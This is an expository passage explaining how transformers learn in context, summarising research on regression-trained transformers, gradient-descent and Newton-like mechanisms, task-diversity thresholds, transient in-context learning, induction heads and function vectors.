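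A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers called a vector and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer usually has two parts. A feed-forward part processes each vector separately, and an attention part moves information between them. In the attention part, the layer's weights convert each vector into three others, called a query, a key and a value. The layer compares one token's query with another token's key by multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. This gives a score, called the dot product. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one, with higher scores giving larger numbers. The layer multiplies each token's value by its number, adds up the results, and uses the sum to update the first token's vector.

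The weights that produce queries, keys and values stay fixed, but the attention scores depend on the prompt. Attention therefore lets a fixed network combine its inputs differently for each prompt.

### Training on random functions

In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on numbers instead of text. For each training prompt, they drew a random function, such as a linear function of 20 variables, and gave the model a series of inputs with their outputs. The model had to predict each output from the pairs before it. It had 9.5 million weights and was trained on 32 million different functions. Zhang and colleagues describe this method as a way of "learning a learning algorithm" from data.

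Garg and colleagues then tested the model on new linear functions, scaling the errors so that always answering zero would score 1. Least squares can recover a noise-free linear function of 20 inputs exactly from 20 demonstrations, which gives it an error of zero. The transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 demonstrations and 0.0006 after 40.

Memorisation can't explain this. If the model had remembered every function from training and used the one closest to the test function, its error would still have been about 0.2. The model also made some of the same mistakes as least squares. When Garg and colleagues added noise to the outputs, although the training data had none, the model's error rose and then fell again as the data grew. Least squares is known to show the same pattern, called "double descent".

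They also trained models on three other kinds of function.

| Kind of function | Demonstrations | Transformer's error | Error of a conventional method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, but only 3 of the 20 inputs matter | 10 | 0.09 | 0.08 (Lasso, which favours functions with few inputs) |
| Decision trees with four levels | 100 | 0.12 | 0.62 (XGBoost, which combines many small trees) |
| Neural networks with 100 hidden units | 100 | 0.17 | 0.17 (training a network of the same design) |

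The transformer's advantage over XGBoost on trees is less surprising given that it had been trained on millions of trees drawn in the same way as the test trees, whereas XGBoost had no information about how the trees were made. In these trees, for example, only the sign of each input matters. When Garg and colleagues gave XGBoost the signs instead of the full numbers, its error halved to 0.31, still well above the transformer's. The comparison with neural networks is striking because the transformer did as well in one forward pass as the conventional method did by adjusting a network's weights over many steps of training.

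### One attention layer as one step of gradient descent

These results show what the trained models could do, but not how. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) proposed a mechanism simple enough to work through by hand.

Suppose we want to fit a linear function w·x to N demonstrations, where w is a list of coefficients. The average squared error, with a factor of one half for convenience, is

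L(w) = (1/2N) Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)²

Gradient descent, the method that trains most neural networks, repeatedly moves w a little in the direction that reduces the error fastest. With a step size η, one step is

w_new = w − (η/N) Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ

If w starts at zero, the first step gives w_new = (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ. The prediction for a new input x is then

w_new·x = (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ·x)

Linear attention, which is attention without the softmax, computes the same thing. Each key is a demonstration's input xᵢ, each value is its output yᵢ, and the query is the new input x. The layer takes the dot product of the query with each key, multiplies it by the corresponding value, and scales the sum of the results by η/N.

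For example, take two demonstrations, with inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) and outputs 2 and −1. Let η = 2, so that η/N = 1. For the new input (3, 1), the dot products are 3 and 1, and the prediction is 2 × 3 + (−1) × 1 = 5. The coefficients after this step are (2, −1), which fit both demonstrations exactly. One step is enough only because the two inputs are at right angles, each has length one, and η/N is 1. With η = 1, the prediction after one step is 2.5, half the correct value.

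A second layer can then take another step. In Von Oswald and colleagues' construction, each layer subtracts the current prediction for each demonstration from that demonstration's output, so later layers fit the remaining error. In the example with η = 1, the outputs 2 and −1 become 1 and −0.5. Applying the same sum to these adds 1.25, which brings the prediction to 3.75, and a third layer would bring it to 4.375. The network changes the data, which has the same effect on the prediction as updating w, without storing w or changing any of its own weights.

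A construction like this shows only that suitable weights exist. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of linear attention on random linear problems, each with ten inputs and ten demonstrations, to see which weights it would learn. The trained layer's predictions almost exactly matched one step of gradient descent with the best step size. After a simple rescaling, its weights also matched the construction. When inputs were larger than those in training, the errors of both the layer and gradient descent rose steeply in the same way. This agreement outside the training range is good evidence that the layer had learned this procedure and not just something that gives similar answers on familiar data.

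Deeper models did better than gradient descent with one step per layer. Von Oswald and colleagues closely matched them with a variant called GD++, in which each layer also shrinks the inputs along the directions in which they vary most. This makes the variation more even, which helps because ordinary gradient descent is slow when inputs vary much more in some directions than in others.

The construction also needs each input and its output to be in the same token, whereas in ordinary text they come one after the other. When von Oswald and colleagues put them in separate tokens, a two-layer model learned to copy each output next to its input in the first layer and take one gradient step in the second. That copying is related to the induction heads found in language models. The first layer needed softmax to do the copying, but models with softmax in every layer, as in a standard transformer,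 matched the construction less well.

### Identifying the algorithm

A network that fits linear functions could be using any of several methods, many of which give the same answer when the data are plentiful and free of noise. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) looked at cases where the methods give different answers. For example, with eight input variables and only five demonstrations, infinitely many linear functions fit perfectly, and the usual form of least squares picks the one with the smallest coefficients. The predictions of a 16-layer transformer reliably matched that function's, and were much further from those of nearest neighbours or a single gradient step.

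When the outputs were noisy, the transformer's predictions were closest to those of ridge regression, which adds a penalty λ‖w‖² for large coefficients. Akyürek and colleagues drew the true coefficients with variance τ² and the noise with variance σ². The best λ for such data is σ²/τ², and this value also best matched the transformer's predictions at every noise level they tried. The model had thus learned to compute the posterior predictive for its training problems, as we would expect from the argument about log loss, since squared error has the same kind of optimum.

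Smaller models behaved differently. One-layer models most resembled a single step of gradient descent, but not closely. Models with two to four layers resembled ridge regression even on noise-free data, and those with eight or more resembled least squares. So which algorithm a transformer learns depends partly on how much computation it can do.

A model can match an algorithm's predictions without following the same steps, so Akyürek and colleagues looked for the intermediate steps with probes, small networks trained to read a particular quantity from a model's activations. In a 16-layer model, a probe could recover the sum Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ by about layer 7 and the least-squares coefficients by about layer 12. One would compute them in the same order by hand, and the sum also appears in the gradient step above. The probes did much worse on a control model trained on a single fixed function, which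 had nothing to learn from its prompts. This is suggestive, but a probe shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it to make its prediction.

In *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023), Fu, Chen and colleagues argued that the trained models improve too quickly from layer to layer to be running gradient descent. They took a 12-layer transformer like Garg and colleagues', read out a prediction after every layer, and found how many steps of a known method matched each prediction most closely.

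The method that fitted best was a form of Newton's method. Least squares requires the inverse of a matrix, and Newton's method finds it by successive approximation. For a single number s, it improves a guess m at 1/s by computing

m_new = 2m − s·m²

If the relative error of the guess is e = 1 − s·m, the new error is e². Over four steps, an error of 0.6 becomes 0.36, then 0.13, 0.017 and 0.0003. Gradient descent multiplies the error by a constant at each step. If that constant is 0.6, four steps reduce an error of 0.6 to 0.08.

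From about the third layer to the ninth, each layer of the transformer made as much progress as three steps of Newton's method. Gradient descent needed exponentially more steps to match the same layers, and hundreds to match the progress of some single layers. The difference was even clearer when half of the directions in the data had 100 times the variance of the others. Matching the transformer then took about 2,000 steps of gradient descent, compared with 21 steps of Newton's method.

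Fu and colleagues also proved that a transformer can carry out k Newton steps with k + 8 layers. But that construction performs one step per layer, and the trained model performed about three, so it can't have been following the construction exactly. Another fast method, BFGS, tracked the layers similarly. Fu and colleagues claim only that the model approximates some second-order method, meaning one that takes the curvature of the error into account.

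This conflicts with von Oswald and colleagues' work less than the two papers' titles suggest, because von Oswald's deeper models had also outperformed plain gradient descent by correcting for curvature. *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (2024) offers a possible explanation for the Newton-like speed, and Fu and colleagues read it as showing that a variant of gradient descent can approximate the inverse implicitly. The idea also applies beyond fitting straight lines. In *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?*, Giannou, Yang and colleagues (2024) showed that a transformer with suitable weights can approximate second-order methods for logistic regression, a standard way to predict which of two classes an item belongs to.

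### The gap between these models and language models

Researchers either chose these transformers' weights by hand or trained the models only on regression problems. Some researchers nevertheless claimed that ordinary language models perform gradient descent as they read demonstrations. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, objected that this claim treats evidence for one hypothesis as evidence for another. The first hypothesis is that, for a given task, some transformer weights make in-context learning equivalent to gradient descent. The second is that the weights produced by pretraining on natural text do so for any well-defined task.

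They first pointed out that von Oswald and colleagues' construction needs the scaling factor η/N built into the weights, even though N, the number of demonstrations, varies from prompt to prompt. In a model the size of LLaMA-7B, the query and key matrices would also have to be more than 99.99% zeros, but the real matrices have far fewer entries near zero.

The point about zeros rules out only the literal construction and leaves many equivalent ones possible. Von Oswald and colleagues had noted that their construction is not unique, because only certain products of the matrices matter. A network could also store the same information in rotated coordinates, where the equivalent matrices would have few zeros.

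A second argument concerns the order of the examples, which doesn't affect the result of gradient descent on a whole batch. Anything equivalent to it must therefore ignore order too. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B eight demonstrations from a news classification task in ten different orders. The model's output probabilities varied considerably more across these orders than they did after fine-tuning on the same examples, even with versions of gradient descent that process examples one at a time.

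They also compared the outputs directly. On four datasets, they either put one to eight demonstrations in the prompt or fine-tuned the model on them and prompted it without any. The prompted and fine-tuned models ranked the most likely next tokens quite differently. Reordering the demonstrations in a prompt changed the rankings much less. Prompting was usually more accurate. Fine-tuning on eight film reviews gave only 49% accuracy, and reaching 75% took 512 reviews.

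This is strong evidence that giving LLaMA-7B a few demonstrations is not equivalent to fine-tuning it on them. It is weaker evidence about the small transformers, where gradient descent updates a tiny linear model represented in the activations, not the network's own weights. Shen and colleagues tried to cover that case by fine-tuning only part of one layer, but they acknowledge they could not search every possible part. They call the equivalence an open hypothesis. Sensitivity to order also doesn't rule out learning in general, because a learner that gives more weight to recent examples is sensitive to order too.

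### Context as an implicit change of weights

In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved that context affects a transformer layer exactly as a particular change to its weights would. The result applies to pretrained language models as well as small models.

The proof is short. Let a be the attention output for a token without the context and a′ the output with it. The feed-forward part begins by multiplying what it receives by a weight matrix W, so with the context it computes Wa′. Now remove the context and add to W the matrix

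ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Multiplying a by the new matrix gives Wa + W(a′ − a) = Wa′, as before. With single numbers, if W = 3 and the context raises the attention output from 2 to 2.5, the result is 7.5, the same as leaving the output at 2 and raising W to 3.75. ΔW has rank one, the simplest kind of matrix other than zero, and is the smallest change that works. Dherin and colleagues extend the result to stacks of layers with the shortcut connections that real transformers have.

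The theorem requires no assumptions about softmax or the form of the prompt, so it is far more general than the earlier constructions. But it can't show whether a model is learning, because it holds even for a network with random, untrained weights and for a prompt of gibberish. The weight change also depends on the token being processed, so a new question about the same demonstrations needs a different ΔW. In ordinary fine-tuning, the same weight change applies to every question.

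Dherin and colleagues also write the successive changes from each context token as gradient descent steps. They concede that one can rewrite any sequence of additive changes this way. Their experiments are more informative. In a transformer trained on linear regression, the implicit changes reduced the error in much the same way as fine-tuning on the same demonstrations and pointed in similar directions. For a one-layer model, they also found a single fixed change that approximated the effect of the context on new inputs, and the approximation improved as they fitted it to more examples, up to 100. These experiments used small regression models, so they don't resolve Shen and colleagues' objection about models trained on text.

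Two studies from 2026 suggest that the gap is real. Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning*, dropped the usual assumption that the demonstrations are independent, because nearby items in real sequences tend to resemble each other. When only the demonstrations were correlated, ℓ of them worked like a smaller number of independent ones,

ℓ_eff = ℓ(1 + ρ)/(k₂ + ρ)

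where ρ is the variance of the noise and k₂ measures the correlation, with a value of 1 for independent data. If k₂ is 2 and there is no noise, 40 demonstrations are worth 20. When the new input was also correlated with the demonstrations, models could use this to predict better, but softmax attention gained much more from it than linear attention did. Theories based on linear attention therefore leave out something that standard transformers do with realistic data.

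In *When Context Sticks*, Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on prompts that each followed a single linear or quadratic function. They then tested the models on prompts that switched from one kind to the other. The more linear demonstrations came first, the worse the models predicted the quadratic function that followed. Adding quadratic demonstrations reduced the error, with diminishing returns. The training may explain this effect, since none of the training prompts switched functions. Language models, by contrast, had tended to follow whichever labelling rule came last.

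A network with fixed weights can therefore carry out a real learning algorithm, and ordinary training can find one when the training data consist of suitable problems. Success at regression doesn't show whether pretraining on text produces anything similar. No one has traced the computation behind Claude 3 Opus's predictions as researchers have for the small models.

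## When does training on many tasks produce a learner that handles new ones?

Garg and colleagues trained small transformers to fit lines using a new random function in every prompt, so remembering old functions was useless. Language models instead learn from text, which contains a finite number of tasks, many of them recurring. A network could lower its loss on text by memorising these tasks and checking which one fits the context, but it would then fail on tasks it had not memorised. Several groups have trained small networks on fixed lists of tasks to find out when networks memorise in this way.

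### Two predictors for the same data

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) drew M random linear functions of eight inputs and trained transformers only on those functions. Each training prompt used one of them, with fresh inputs and noise. The test functions came from the same normal distribution but were not among the M training functions.

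They compared the networks with two ideal predictors. One is the posterior predictive for a learner whose prior gives every listed function the same probability and everything else zero. It estimates the coefficients as

ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢwᵢ, with pᵢ ∝ exp(−(1/2σ²) Σⱼ (yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)²)

where σ² is the variance of the noise. The better a listed function wᵢ fits the demonstrations, the more weight it gets. On listed functions, nothing can beat this predictor on average.

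The other is ridge regression,

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

where the rows of X are the demonstrations' inputs and y holds their outputs. This is the posterior predictive for a prior that covers every function the distribution could produce, and nothing can beat it on average on new functions.

An example with one input shows how they differ. Suppose the list contains only the slopes 1 and 3, every demonstration has the input 1, σ² is 0.25, and the outputs happen to have no noise.

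| True slope | Predictor | Estimate after 1 demonstration | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (on the list) | List average | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 3 (on the list) | Ridge | 2.40 | 2.93 |
| 2.2 (new) | List average | 2.66 | 3.00 |
| 2.2 (new) | Ridge | 1.76 | 2.15 |

On the new slope, more demonstrations only make the list average more certain of the wrong answer.

The training loss measures error only on the listed functions, so a network that minimised it completely would make the same predictions as the list average, however long the list was.

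### The threshold

With up to about 64 functions on the list, the transformers behaved like the list average, doing almost as well as possible on listed functions and badly on new ones. With longer lists, they behaved more like ridge regression. At 32,768 functions they matched it on new functions, while the list average remained much worse.

The change looks gradual when the amount of training is fixed, but varying it reveals a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ functions (16,384 and 32,768). Raventós and colleagues doubled and then quadrupled the number of prompts without lengthening the list. The extra prompts moved the network away from ridge regression for lists of 2¹⁰ (1,024) to 2¹⁴ functions, but closer to it for lists of 2¹⁵ or more. This is surprising because more training on the same list would be expected to encourage memorising at any length. Even the shortest training run, with 128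 million prompts, repeated each function in a list of 32,768 about 3,900 times.

Beyond this threshold, the networks did worse on their own training functions than the list average would have. Their success on new functions depended on their not fully minimising the training loss.

Raventós and colleagues tested whether the networks had memorised the list imprecisely. They blurred the list average by replacing each listed function with a cloud of similar ones. Even with the amount of blur that worked best on new functions, the transformers beat the blurred average. Undertraining is another possible explanation, but giving a smaller network four times as much training did not move its threshold, which lay between 2¹¹ and 2¹² functions.

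The threshold grew slowly as the problem got harder. It was roughly 2¹⁴, 2¹⁵ and 2¹⁶ for functions of 8, 16 and 32 inputs, although the number of functions needed to cover the space grows exponentially. Weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, lowered the threshold but also reduced accuracy somewhat. Making the small network deeper or wider raised the threshold, presumably because a larger network can memorise more functions.

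### From digits to clothing

Linear functions are all of one kind, so a network that handles new ones shows only limited generalization. Kirsch and colleagues aimed for broader generalization using MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. They made each task by applying a random linear transformation to the pixels and reassigning the ten labels. The network received a series of labeled images and had to label the next one.

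The network's behaviour changed in three phases as the number of training tasks rose. With few tasks, it memorised them and gained nothing from the demonstrations. With more, it used the demonstrations to identify the task, so its accuracy improved over the course of a prompt, but only on tasks from training. With at least 2¹³ (8,192) tasks and a large enough network, accuracy also improved on new scramblings and on a different dataset of clothing pictures. An ordinary classifier that saw one image at a time never began to generalise in this way, and the number of tasks it could handle grew only in proportion to its size.

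The table shows how well the transformer, trained only on scrambled digits, labelled a hundredth image after 99 demonstrations. Guessing would be right about 10% of the time. The table compares the transformer with a network that started from scratch and updated its weights after each of the same images.

| Test images | Transformer, fixed weights | Network trained on the 99 images |
|---|---|---|
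| Handwritten digits | 73.7% | 70.3% |
| Clothing | 62.2% | 50.8% |
| Japanese characters | 53.4% | 37.9% |
| Photographs of animals and vehicles | 19.4% | 14.8% |
| Photographs of house numbers | 14.6% | 10.2% |

The transfer from digits to clothing is impressive because training included no pictures of clothing. On photographs, the transformer barely beat guessing, but 99 scrambled photographs may be too few examples for any learner. When Kirsch and colleagues preprocessed all images with a network already trained on photographs, accuracy on animals and vehicles rose to about 45%.

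Across several designs, a network's accuracy depended less on its number of weights than on the size of the memory it could use while reading a prompt. Transformers have an especially large memory because they keep vectors for every item in the context. Training could also stall, with the loss hardly moving for about 35,000 steps and then dropping sharply. The stall lasted longer with more tasks, so with very many tasks, training could end before the network learned. Keeping the same label assignment in part of each training batch removed the stall, apparently because memorising something easy helped the network start learning. Kirsch and colleagues suspect that language also contains such easy tasks.

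A bigger network helped here, but in the regression experiments it raised the number of tasks required. Both can be true if a network needs a certain size to carry out a learning algorithm, and any capacity beyond that also makes memorising easier.

### Outside the trained functions

In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) asked what happens when the new task is of a different kind from those in training. They trained transformers on mixtures of different kinds of functions, such as linear functions that use all 20 inputs and linear functions that use only two. Given demonstrations from either kind, the network did about as well as one trained on that kind alone, so having to work out which kind it faced barely hurt its performance.

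Yadlowsky and colleagues then trained networks on straight lines and sine waves of a single input and tested them on weighted sums of a line and a wave. The networks predicted well when either the line or the wave dominated the sum, but erratically when both contributed substantially. The networks also failed on waves with frequencies far outside the usual range in training. The researchers concluded that in-context learning may depend more on what the pretraining data covers than on any basic ability to generalise.

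Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) reached a similar view in *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?* and described the failures more exactly. When a network trained only on linear functions was given demonstrations of a quadratic one, its predictions roughly matched those of a linear model fitted to the demonstrations by gradient descent. Networks trained only on quadratic functions, or only on small neural networks, likewise fitted the kind of function they were trained on to whatever demonstrations they were given. On four unfamiliar kinds of function, including cubic ones, a network trained on all three kinds did about as well as the best of the three networks trained on a single kind.

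This is a form of learning, because the fitted function need not have appeared in training. But it must come from a fixed family of functions, a limitation that least squares shares.

In the same study, Wang and colleagues concluded that labelling inputs with arbitrary symbols such as "foo" and "bar" combines a familiar rule with retrieval and is no evidence of learning a new task. Their network had to apply a hidden linear function to each input, round the result to get a class, and output that class's symbol, which it could look up in an earlier demonstration of the same class. The more symbols they used in training, the better the network handled symbols it had never seen. When they replaced the linear function with a quadratic one, the network failed, and training with more symbols did not help.

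That fits the earlier observation that a model that passes the "foo" and "bar" test has learned only new names for familiar classes. But it does not explain away every result with arbitrary labels, because a language model has learned far more rules than a network trained only on linear functions.

Wang and colleagues therefore also tested Llama-3-8B. The inputs were the vectors the model uses to represent words, and a random linear rule assigned each to one of ten classes. Accuracy stayed near the 10% expected from guessing, even with hundreds of demonstrations. The model did much better when it only had to find an earlier copy of the same input and repeat what followed. A GPT-2 network trained on the classification task learned it, so the task can be learned. But training on text gives a model no practice in applying linear rules to word vectors, which makes this an extreme test.

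In a more natural setting, each sentence could be classified by sentiment, type or location, and the labels were nonsense strings. With more demonstrations, the model's answers followed the intended criterion more often. The model was selecting among familiar rules, as the small networks did.

### What "general" can mean

No learner can succeed on every possible task. For example, there are eight strings of three bits, so there are 2⁸, or 256, rules that assign one of two labels to each string. If the demonstrations reveal the labels of six strings, four rules are still possible. For either remaining string, two of those rules give one label and two give the other, so any prediction is right under exactly half of them. Averaged over all 256 rules, least squares, a transformer and random guessing all have 50% accuracy on strings that were not in the demonstrations.

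By the no-free-lunch theorem, a learner can beat guessing on some rules only by doing worse than guessing on others. "General-purpose" therefore has to mean successful across a wide family of tasks. The useful questions are how much wider that family is than the set of training tasks and whether it includes the tasks people care about.

Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, measured the first of these for linear functions. A linear function of ten inputs whose coefficient vector has length one can be represented as a point on a sphere. They trained transformers on functions within a certain angle of one pole and tested them on functions as far away as the opposite pole, where the functions are nearly the negatives of those near the first pole.

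When the training region reached less than about 120° from the pole, the networks did well inside it and worse outside. From about 120°, they did equally well everywhere. With noisy outputs, the threshold was about 135°. A 120° cap covers about 94% of the sphere in ten dimensions but only 75% in three, and the threshold was near 120° in both. Even with a cap that large, test functions near the opposite pole were at least 55° from any training function. A Bayesian learner with a prior confined to the training region could at best choose the nearest function inside it, so these networks again did better on new tasks than the ideal predictor for their training data.

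Networks trained on a small region beat least squares there when given only a few demonstrations, because training had already narrowed the range of likely answers.

Goddard and colleagues also varied the number of training functions, from 4 to 2,048. Networks trained on few functions memorised them. Those trained on many functions from a narrow region could handle new ones only from that region. Networks needed many functions from a wide region to handle the whole sphere. The number of tasks is therefore an incomplete measure of diversity, since a network trained on thousands of similar tasks may handle only new tasks that resemble them.

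All these functions were linear, so the results don't address the failures on sums of lines and waves. Goddard and colleagues suggest that success may depend on the type of change between training and test.

For a simplified transformer with linear attention, Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, calculated exactly how such a change affects the error. They described each set of tasks by a covariance matrix, which records how much the coefficients vary in each direction. A rough measure of mismatch is

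(1/d) tr(C_test C_train⁻¹)

where d is the number of inputs and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. When the two matrices share the same directions, this is the average ratio of test variance to training variance. Suppose the training tasks have variances of 1.8 and 0.2 in two directions. Test tasks with the same variances give a mismatch of 1. If the two variances swap places, the mismatch is 4.6, mostly because the test tasks now vary greatly in a direction that hardly varied in training.

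The full formula also accounts for noise, context length and the limited number of training tasks. In a standard two-layer transformer with softmax attention, its rank correlation with the actual error was 0.99, compared with 0.96 for the rough measure and 0.39 for a common measure of similarity between representations.

The formula implies that adding training tasks from the same distribution can make a network worse on test tasks that are badly aligned with that distribution. It also implies that training on the test distribution is not always best. Letey and colleagues considered tasks whose variance falls off as a power law, with a few strong directions and many weak ones. When training tasks were scarce, networks did better if the training distribution was more concentrated on the strong directions than the test distribution was. These networks learned a few directions well instead of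 many poorly. Too much concentration left out variation that mattered at test time, and the advantage weakened as the number of training tasks grew.

### Learners that fade

A network can also acquire in-context learning and then lose it. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) returned to the experiments with handwritten characters, in which a network can either memorise each character's label or copy it from the context. They trained for up to 50 million steps, whereas the original study had stopped after 500,000.

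The test of in-context learning randomly assigned new labels to familiar characters in each prompt, which made memorised labels useless. Accuracy on this test rose to a peak and then declined, while memorised knowledge slowly grew. The training loss kept falling, so it did not reveal the decline. In-context learning declined even though copying from the context would have solved every training sequence.

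Making the networks deeper did not prevent the decline. Training on more characters slowed it, as did a moderately uneven distribution, with some characters common and most rare. A penalty on large weights seemed to stop it, but those networks then memorised little or nothing. Singh and colleagues suspect that in-context learning and memorisation compete for limited space in the network. In support of this, penalising weights in the feed-forward layers, where earlier work had located stored facts, preserved in-context learning, while penalising those in the attention layers did not.

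Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, proposed one explanation for both the threshold and the fading. They treat training itself as Bayesian inference between a memorising predictor, like the list average, and a general one, like ridge regression. In slightly simplified notation,

log odds of memorising = γN^(1−α)ΔL − C

N is the amount of training. ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is on the training tasks. C is a penalty for that predictor's greater complexity, which grows with the number of tasks because the predictor has to store them all. The constants γ and α describe how quickly evidence from training accumulates.

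Early in training, N is small, so the penalty dominates and the network behaves like the general predictor. As N grows, the first term can exceed the penalty, and the network starts to memorise. A longer list delays this because it raises C and usually shrinks ΔL. If α were 0.5, for example, doubling C would make the general phase last four times as long, and halving ΔL as well would make it sixteen times as long.

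Wurgaft and colleagues estimated each predictor's complexity by compressing the code and data it needs. Their model predicted the outputs of transformers very closely in linear regression, image-like classification and guessing the contents of an urn, with only three constants fitted in each setting. Its main limitation is that it assumes only two predictors are available.

On this account, the task threshold is not a permanent boundary. Raventós and colleagues reported that beyond it, further training only brings a network closer to ridge regression. But in the urn task, Wurgaft and colleagues found that even networks with many training tasks slowly moved towards memorising. The disagreement may matter little in practice, because under the same formula the general phase can last indefinitely when the two predictors give nearly the same answers.

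### From toy tasks to text

We can't tell which side of such a threshold a language model is on, because nobody knows how to count the tasks in a text corpus. Raventós and colleagues were hopeful because a moderate number of tasks was enough in their experiments, but they also warned that more data without more variety made networks below the threshold worse at new tasks. Yadlowsky and colleagues tried to bring the toy experiments closer to language by turning the numbers into tokens, but the attempt failed because the loss barely fell during training.

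Text has properties that favoured lasting in-context learning in the small networks, notably a huge number of rare items. Singh and colleagues suggested this may be why no one had reported in-context learning fading in large language models. They thought the risk was greatest for small models that developers train for a very long time to make them cheap to run, but they did not test any language model.

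One comparison suggests that the narrowest toy results understate what pretraining on text can do. Claude 3 Opus did very well on the kind of function that the small networks failed on, a line with waves added. It is a far larger model, and textbooks contain many formulas that add unlike terms, so its training may have covered similar sums. The small networks were never trained on combinations of two kinds of function. A language model's ability to handle a new combination may therefore depend on whether its training text included other combinations, as well as on whether it knows the parts.

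## What happens inside a language model as it reads demonstrations?

Researchers can run an open language model and change its activations partway through. If they switch off one part and the model can no longer do a task, the model needed that part. If they copy activations from one prompt into another and the model starts doing the first prompt's task, those activations represented the task in some form. Such experiments can help show whether a model recalls a task or works it out, which accuracy scores often can't do.

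Most of them concern attention heads. Each layer's attention part has several heads, each with its own queries, keys and values, and the layer adds their outputs to the token's vector. GPT-J, for example, has 28 layers with 16 heads each.

### Induction heads

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues argued that one simple circuit might account for most in-context learning. Suppose that a text contains the token A followed by B, and that A later appears again. The circuit makes the model more likely to predict B. It needs two heads in different layers:

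1. At every position, a head in an earlier layer copies information about the previous token into the current token's vector. The vector for B now includes the information that A came before it.
2. At the second A, the induction head, in a later layer, produces a query that matches tokens preceded by A. The key for B matches, so the head attends strongly to B.
3. The head copies B's identity into the vector at the second A, which raises the probability of B as the next token.

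Induction heads continue the pattern "A B ... A" with B, for any tokens A and B, even in a string of random tokens. A standard one-layer transformer can't do this, because its keys contain nothing about the previous token. Induction heads can also make predictions worse. In the opening of a Harry Potter novel, "Dursley" follows the first two uses of "Mrs", and models that had just formed induction heads became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter".

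Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. In models with more than one layer, the difference rose abruptly from under 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed level. A difference of 0.4 means the typical probability of the correct token was about 50% higher at the 500th token than at the 50th. Induction heads formed during the same period. When they changed the architecture so that a single layer could use information about the previous token, one-layer models showed the improvement too, and deeper models showed it earlier.

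The strongest evidence comes from removing heads. In small models with only attention layers, almost all the in-context learning seemed to come from induction heads. The results were harder to interpret in small models that also had feed-forward layers, because these can interact with attention. Olsson and colleagues did not remove heads from their largest models, which had up to 13 billion weights. There they relied mainly on timing, since induction heads formed at the same stage of training as in-context learning improved. Timing can mislead, because other useful circuits could also form at that stage if it is when a model first learns to combine heads across layers.

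Some heads in the 13-billion-weight model did more than copy exact sequences. One head that qualified as an induction head on random tokens also matched words across English, French and German versions of a sentence. Another was tested on invented lines such as "April frog: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines in the same category as the current one. Finding a similar case and copying its label would be enough for many classification tasks.

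*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) extends the causal evidence to somewhat larger models, using artificial token sequences. Switching off every induction head reduced performance to chance in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights. A model with 3 billion weights did much worse but stayed above chance. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference.

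### A task in one vector

Copying can't explain how a model names a country's capital when that capital appears nowhere in the prompt. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, looked for an internal state that represents such a task. With the prompt "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →", for example, they saved the vector at the last arrow from a layer partway through the model. They then gave the model only "Corn →" and replaced the arrow's vector at the same layer with the saved one. The model could now answer "Yellow" without seeing any demonstrations. The saved vector couldn't simply contain this answer, because the prompt it came from didn't mention corn.

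Across 18 simple tasks and seven models with 2.8 billion to 30 billion parameters, this procedure kept 80% to 90% of the accuracy the models had with demonstrations. Without the vector or any demonstrations, they reached only 10% to 20%. The vector could also override conflicting demonstrations. When the prompt showed how to pick the last item in a list but the inserted vector came from picking the first, the model picked the first item 78% of the time.

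Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced a similar vector to particular heads. They recorded each head's average output on correct prompts for a task. Then they ran the model on prompts with shuffled labels, replaced one head's output with its recorded average, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. In GPT-J, they chose the ten heads with the largest effects and added their average outputs to get a "function vector". The table shows average accuracy on six tasks, counting only questions that the model could answer when given ten correct demonstrations.

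| Model and prompt | Without the vector | With the vector |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, no demonstrations | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-J, shuffled labels | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| Llama 2 70B, no demonstrations | 8.2% | 83.8% |
| Llama 2 70B, shuffled labels | 52.3% | 96.5% |

The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. After a phrase of the form "The word 'x' means", GPT-J gave x's opposite 55% of the time with the vector and 1.5% without it.

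This looks much like recalling a stored task. A vector for "country to capital" need not contain any capitals, since the model's weights already store them. Adding the vector in late layers has little effect, so the layers after it must do much of the computation. Todd and colleagues compare the vector to a reference to a function in a computer program, which triggers a procedure but doesn't carry it out itself.

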